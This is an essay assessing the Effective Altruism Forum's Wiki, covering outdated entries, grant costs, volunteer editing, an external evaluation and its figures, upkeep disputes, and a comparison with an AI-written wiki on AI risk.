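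The Forum has a better page on governance than the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research. The AI Alignment Forum's page is three sentences on how to make sure that society at large benefits from powerful AI. It treats technical alignment as a necessary step towards that goal but not a sufficient one, which gives governance the broader aim. The Forum's AI safety entry instead treats governance and alignment as two branches of the same effort. The AI Alignment Forum also has a general "AI" tag that covers alignment, safety and governance together. This avoids disputes over boundaries but is less helpful to someone who wants only one of the three.

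### How fast entries go out of date

When CEA announced the Wiki, a critic who had used an employer's internal wiki warned that information goes stale amazingly quickly. Gertler, who had used one too, thought the comparison misleading because a company's wiki becomes wrong whenever someone changes a password or renames a menu item. An entry like "Longtermism" or "Wild Animal Suffering" might occasionally need expanding, but its text would rarely become wrong suddenly.

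The definitions support his view. The definition of AI governance is as usable now as it was in 2022, and the argument about future people in the existential risk entry has lasted since EA Concepts. The distinctions between kinds of AI also still hold.

Statements about the present have held up less well. According to the artificial intelligence entry, AI systems "today" are better than the smartest people at chess but much worse at tasks such as writing academic papers. The second claim was false by late 2026, because AI systems could write papers and produce original results for them. Under the Wiki's own rule, the sentence should have begun with the date of writing, such as "As of August 2022", and it would then have remained an accurate record.

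It can be harder to notice when claims about an organisation's views become outdated. The alignment entry relies on 80,000 Hours' list of problems from 2021. The organisation now calls the whole "cluster of challenges" from advanced AI the most pressing problem facing humanity, in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. The entry is still right that 80,000 Hours gives AI a very high priority, but it describes only part of the organisation's current view.

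Gertler's standard also fails to catch entries that are still accurate but have fallen behind the discussion. The entry cites no source for the objection that existential risks are too unlikely and poorly understood. The posts underneath include the philosopher David Thorstad's criticisms from 2022 and 2023, a May 2025 question about whether anyone has a convincing reply to them, and a June 2026 essay on whether leading estimates of existential risk are 50,000 times too high. Someone who read only the entry would learn that the objection exists, but not who makes it or how the argument goes.

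In 2021, Gertler wrote that, at a bare minimum, volunteers would look at many entries about once a year, especially those on active research areas. The entries on AI alignment and AI governance both cover active research areas, but nobody has changed their text since July 2022. A check that leads to no edit isn't recorded, so volunteers may still have reviewed them. But the AI governance entry's reading list stops in 2021, which a reviewer could have noticed in a few minutes.

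## Judging whether the Wiki repays the work

Grants paid for more than half of the Wiki's early text, and the grantmakers published their reasons. Jonas Vollmer, who recommended the first grant of $17,000 in 2020, hoped the Wiki would help people learn the movement's ideas, introduce newcomers to them, and find research scattered across journals, blogs and websites.

In the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Max Daniel explained a second grant, of $34,200 for six months. Slightly more than half was for Stafforini's salary, and he could spend the rest on assistants. Daniel's main hope was also to help newcomers, who often complained that they couldn't find authoritative sources or readable summaries. The Wiki might also establish shared terms and give students and professionals small, satisfying tasks, which Daniel thought the movement badly lacked. Writers of entries have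 to decide which works matter most and where people disagree, so a wiki might get more people to make those judgments in public.

Daniel's biggest concern was that most similar projects had failed. Daniel would have liked an analysis of why, and an argument that this one would be different. Another concern was that Stafforini had perhaps written too much before showing it to readers. Before another renewal, Daniel wanted a fuller strategy, readership figures, and an assessment of the quality of volunteers' work. A commenter objected that the list of failures omitted LessWrong's new wiki, the closest precedent, which people were actively editing. Daniel hadn't known about it and agreed it was an interesting data point.

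### The Editing Festival

The Editing Festival of spring 2021 was the first real test of whether volunteers would contribute. CEA asked users to improve entries and to tag every post that had at least 25 karma. It promised at least $5,000 in prizes, given as donations to charities, and 13 people eventually shared $5,050. Michael Aird, who ran the thread of proposed tags as MichaelA, won $2,000 for adding more than 500 tags and writing more of the Wiki than anyone except Stafforini. Maria Shakhova, who had only ever written one comment on the Forum, won $750 for adding more than 800 tags.

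The taggers met the target and then tagged all but three of the posts with 20 to 24 karma. In the first week of May they added about 100 tags a day, roughly triple the rate of early April, but the rate later fell to its earlier level. The organisers were disappointed. However, much of the festival's work was clearing a backlog, and the lower rate was still enough to give each new post three or four tags.

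Topic pages had about 4,400 views between 1 January and 24 February, averaging 56 seconds each, and about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May, averaging 81 seconds. Some of the increase must have come from the festival, since people open pages to edit them. CEA was also testing a redirect from some EA Concepts pages to the matching Wiki entries. EA Concepts lost about 4,000 views between the two periods while the Wiki gained about 12,000, so the redirect could explain up to a third of the increase, though the organisers thought it explained only a small fraction. "Longtermism", the most visited topic, had 253 views in the later period, fewer than five a day.

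The results for entries were worse. Almost all the edits came from Stafforini, his assistant Leonardo and Aird, and the grant paid two of them. Stafforini had looked into other communities' wikis and concluded that they mostly failed for lack of contributors. The team later let users vote on edits, as they do on posts. Stafforini expected voting to attract more editors and was surprised when it seemed to make no difference.

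### An outside evaluation

In December, Nuño Sempere (2021) compared the funders' hopes with the first year's results in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, which he wrote for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the evaluation and read it before publication, and the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for it. These ties could have made his verdict more favourable, but Sempere began sceptical of the Wiki and published several unflattering figures.

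By Stafforini's count, the Wiki had about 115,000 words in September 2021. He had written 65,000 of them, and volunteers had written 18,000. The other 32,000 came from EA Concepts, so the grants had not paid for them. The table shows the total of the two grants, $51,200, divided by several measures of output.

| Measure | Quantity | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All words in the Wiki | 115,000 | $0.45 |
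| Words not imported from EA Concepts | 83,000 | $0.62 |
| Stafforini's published words | 65,000 | $0.79 |
| Stafforini's words, including unpublished notes | 200,000 | $0.26 |
| Page views, October 2020 to October 2021 | 68,627 | $0.75 |

Sempere thought Stafforini's work was inexpensive compared with similar jobs, but the rates Sempere collected only partly support this. Experienced freelance writers charged about $0.30 a word and junior ghostwriters $0.50, both less than Stafforini's published text cost. Only senior ghostwriters and top freelance journalists charged more. The lower figure of $0.26 a word for Stafforini's work includes private notes, which readers can't use until he publishes them. Still, an ordinary freelance rate may not cover the reading that an encyclopedia entry requires.

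This estimate of the cost per view is probably too low, because topic pages already had readers before the Wiki. In January and February 2021 they had about 80 views a day, or about 29,000 a year. If those views would have continued without the Wiki, the grants paid for about 39,000 extra views at $1.30 each. For comparison, Sempere estimated a cost of $0.10 per view for videos by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube.

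The same data suggest that readers stayed after the festival. If the other months before April resembled January and February, topic pages averaged about 290 views a day from late May to the end of September, close to the 310 a day in April and May.

Sempere was more worried about the hours of work. Stafforini usually worked 35 hours a week, though this had recently dropped to 20, which gives between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year. Readers spent about as long on the pages: 1,016 hours by Sempere's calculation, or 1,800 by an earlier estimate from Ben West of CEA. Sempere thought an hour of reading by people who were probably more junior was a poor return on an hour of an experienced person's work.

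The figure of 1,016 hours doesn't match the reported average of 77 seconds per view, which would give about 1,470 hours for 68,627 views. This is probably because of how Google Analytics, the software that counted the visits, calculated averages. It timed each page by when the visitor opened the next one, so it recorded no time for the last page of a visit. According to Search Engine Journal's *Tick Tock*, it then divided the total time by the number of views excluding these last pages, or exits. That would explain the difference if about 31% of the views were exits, which is plausible, though Sempere did not give the number. If so, the software recorded 1,016 hours, and the true total was nearer 1,470, assuming that people spent as long on their last page as on the others.

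Sempere also counted the edits made by about 140 festival participants, of whom only 36 had edited an entry. Stafforini had made 2,142 edits and Aird 734, together 91% of the 3,175 in the table. The table leaves out everyone who didn't take part in the festival, so this isn't their share of all edits to the Wiki. Most of the other editors already had plenty of karma, so the Wiki was not giving many newcomers a way to contribute. Sempere added that newcomers who wanted to help could write posts or comments instead, with similar benefits.

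He concluded that the funders' main hopes had mostly not come true yet, and that the Wiki's value so far did not seem to justify its cost. He still thought it was probably worth funding, because it might become more useful as the Forum grew and because a wiki needs years to succeed. But he doubted that working on it was the best use of Stafforini's time.

The argument that the Wiki needs years is stronger for some of the hopes than for others, as Sempere recognised. Even a successful reference work would probably start slowly, so a weak first year is little evidence about whether the Wiki would eventually organise research. It is stronger evidence against the supposed demand for small tasks. The festival offered prizes and publicity, so if many people had been waiting for a chance to edit, more should have taken part.

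The fund renewed the grant in a reduced form. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues reported in *September-December 2021* that it paid $31,300 for five months, partly on the basis of Sempere's evaluation. Stafforini would spend 80% of his time on the Wiki and 20% exploring projects where he might do more good. The three grants totaled $82,500.

### Do readers want the text or the list?

A commenter on the evaluation pointed out that time spent on a topic page doesn't include time spent reading the posts it leads to. Someone might spend 20 seconds on the page and then ten minutes reading a good post they found there. On this view, Sempere's comparison of hours could greatly understate the Wiki's benefit.

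The same commenter thought the list of posts was the valuable part and doubted that detailed entries were worth the effort. They argued that volunteers would struggle to summarise a subject like longtermism with the right balance, and that good introductions usually come from one person with a point of view. Even on Wikipedia, they said, one or two editors often write most of a good article. They still wanted every tag to have at least a one-line description.

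Stafforini replied that other people had told him the same, including in a recent survey. He took the question seriously because the answer could determine whether anyone should be paid to write for the Wiki. So far he had preferred to write many short entries rather than a few long ones, but one or two dozen were of medium length, and he asked readers whether they found those useful.

If the commenter was right, much of the grant money went on the text, the less useful half of the page. If not, longer entries might still have been worth trying, since Stafforini's were short and Sempere also wanted more depth. The text and the list share a page, so the traffic figures can't show which of them readers came for. Users' own reports differ too. Sempere occasionally found the tags useful but had hardly used the rest of the Wiki, while Aird often sent entries to newcomers. Another long-term user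 had seen the tags above posts for some time but found the Wiki section only when the evaluation appeared.

The Wiki's text has had at least one use that doesn't depend on the Forum's posts. *Announcing altruismoeficaz net* introduces a Spanish-language site that includes translations of hundreds of entries, most of them brief, along with audio versions. Sempere's figures don't include the site's readers.

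### The dispute over upkeep

The critic who argued for Wikipedia in March 2021 also asked how the Wiki would survive without paid writers. In the comments on *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, Gertler guessed that volunteers would need 15 to 20 hours a month, enough for a few dozen small edits and a couple of new entries. The critic was very confident that this estimate was far too low.

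Gertler explained that he meant a bare minimum, at which the Wiki would decay somewhat but remain useful. For the Wiki to flourish, he suggested three hours a year for each of 500 entries, or 125 hours a month. Across those 500 entries, his minimum comes to less than half an hour a year for each. He hadn't thought much about either number, because he expected paid work to continue for a long time.

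Stafforini admitted that most specialist wikis fail and said this had been his main worry before he applied for the first grant. But he had enjoyed the writing more than he expected. He estimated about a 65% chance that he or a suitable replacement would work on the Wiki full-time for at least five more years.

The critic worried that CEA would lose interest in the Wiki, as it had a history of taking on too many projects and underestimating how much maintenance they would need. The critic wasn't worried about Stafforini losing motivation, since CEA could find another writer. Gertler accepted that CEA had sometimes done this badly, and said he would plan for the long term once the Wiki was running. He compared it to a newsletter he produced. He had no successor in mind for that either, but he didn't expect to stop producing it soon.

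Gertler left first, writing in *Announcing my retirement* that CEA was hiring his replacement. He passed on commenters' ideas for the Wiki in a handover document. Stafforini was still creating entries in April 2022 but had stopped by October, about a year and a half after his forecast. It is unclear exactly when or why he stopped. He had cut his hours in 2021 because of low motivation, which Sempere thought might have come from feeling that people didn't appreciate the Wiki.

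Stafforini now directs Tlön, a small organisation that translates writing on effective altruism and related subjects. His Forum profile lists 4,133 contributions to topics. If these are the same kind of edits that Sempere counted, he made almost half of them after the evaluation. Stafforini says on his website that he is no longer active on the Forum.

CEA staff still approved new entries, but there is no sign that anyone took over the writing full-time. Stafforini's forecast was therefore wrong, though he had given it only a 65% chance. The critic had identified the real weakness. CEA could have looked for another writer, but apparently did not make it a priority.

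### The Forum in 2026

CEA has since cut the staff of the whole Forum. Sarah Cheng, who had run the Forum for about two years, reported in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that its staff fell from the equivalent of about five full-time people to about two in 2025, and to a little over 1.5 in 2026. At 40 hours a week, 1.5 people work about 260 hours a month, so Gertler's 125 hours a month for a flourishing Wiki would take nearly half of their time.

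Cheng left CEA in 2026 and handed the Forum to Toby Tremlett. The two had been working on a new direction for the site that puts ideas ahead of user growth. A good encyclopedia might fit that aim, but Cheng did not mention the Wiki. Cheng also wrote that technical improvements had raised engagement across the Forum surprisingly little, even when they seemed sure to work. Stafforini had seen the same thing with votes on edits.

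Etherington said the Forum had less than one full-time engineer. The pages that moved to the new codebase in June receive a little over 80% of all traffic. The rest of the site, including topic pages, would follow over 12 to 18 months, so some of it may not move until late 2027. Until then, the Wiki's pages run on old code that is slow to fix.

The 80% figure also implies that topic pages receive less than about a fifth of the Forum's traffic, and probably much less, since that fifth also includes user profiles and everything else that has yet to move. CEA does not seem to have published a newer count of the Wiki's page views or edits.

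### A newer wiki, written by AI

The Longterm Wiki, a newer reference work that focuses on AI risk, costs very little to write. Its maker announced it on the Forum as something between an official wiki and a personal project. Language models write all the text, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The maker put the cost at $3 to $6 for a basic page and $10 to $30 for a better one.

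Longterm Wiki's *Entities & Pages* listed 564 pages in April 2026. Even at $30 each, they would have cost about $16,900, not counting the maker's time. That is almost exactly the amount of Stafforini's first grant. In January, the Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment* page had 3,610 words, about 90 times as many as the Forum's entry. The Longterm Wiki page explains the main techniques for aligning AI and lists the limitations of each.

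The text is much less reliable than its length and many numbers make it look. The maker warned that any percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. The alignment page grades current methods B for effectiveness and C− for their chances of working on more capable systems. Some citations are also wrong. One labelled as a 2024 survey of AI researchers links to one from 2022.

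According to Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki*, an automated process grades each page for qualities such as rigour and completeness, and contributors must not set the score by hand. The alignment page scored 91 out of 100 despite the wrong citation. Many of the other automatic checks look for broken links and formatting errors. The list of pages has a column for the risk of hallucination (false statements invented by a language model), but it was blank for all 50 pages on the first screen.

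Low writing costs haven't kept pages up to date either. The alignment page is meant to be updated every 21 days, but in April it had gone about two months without an update, and the pages on superintelligence and existential risk from AI had gone four months. All three had still been updated far more recently than the Forum's entries on AI alignment and AI governance. Another update would cost only a few dollars, but someone would have to be willing to spend time checking it.
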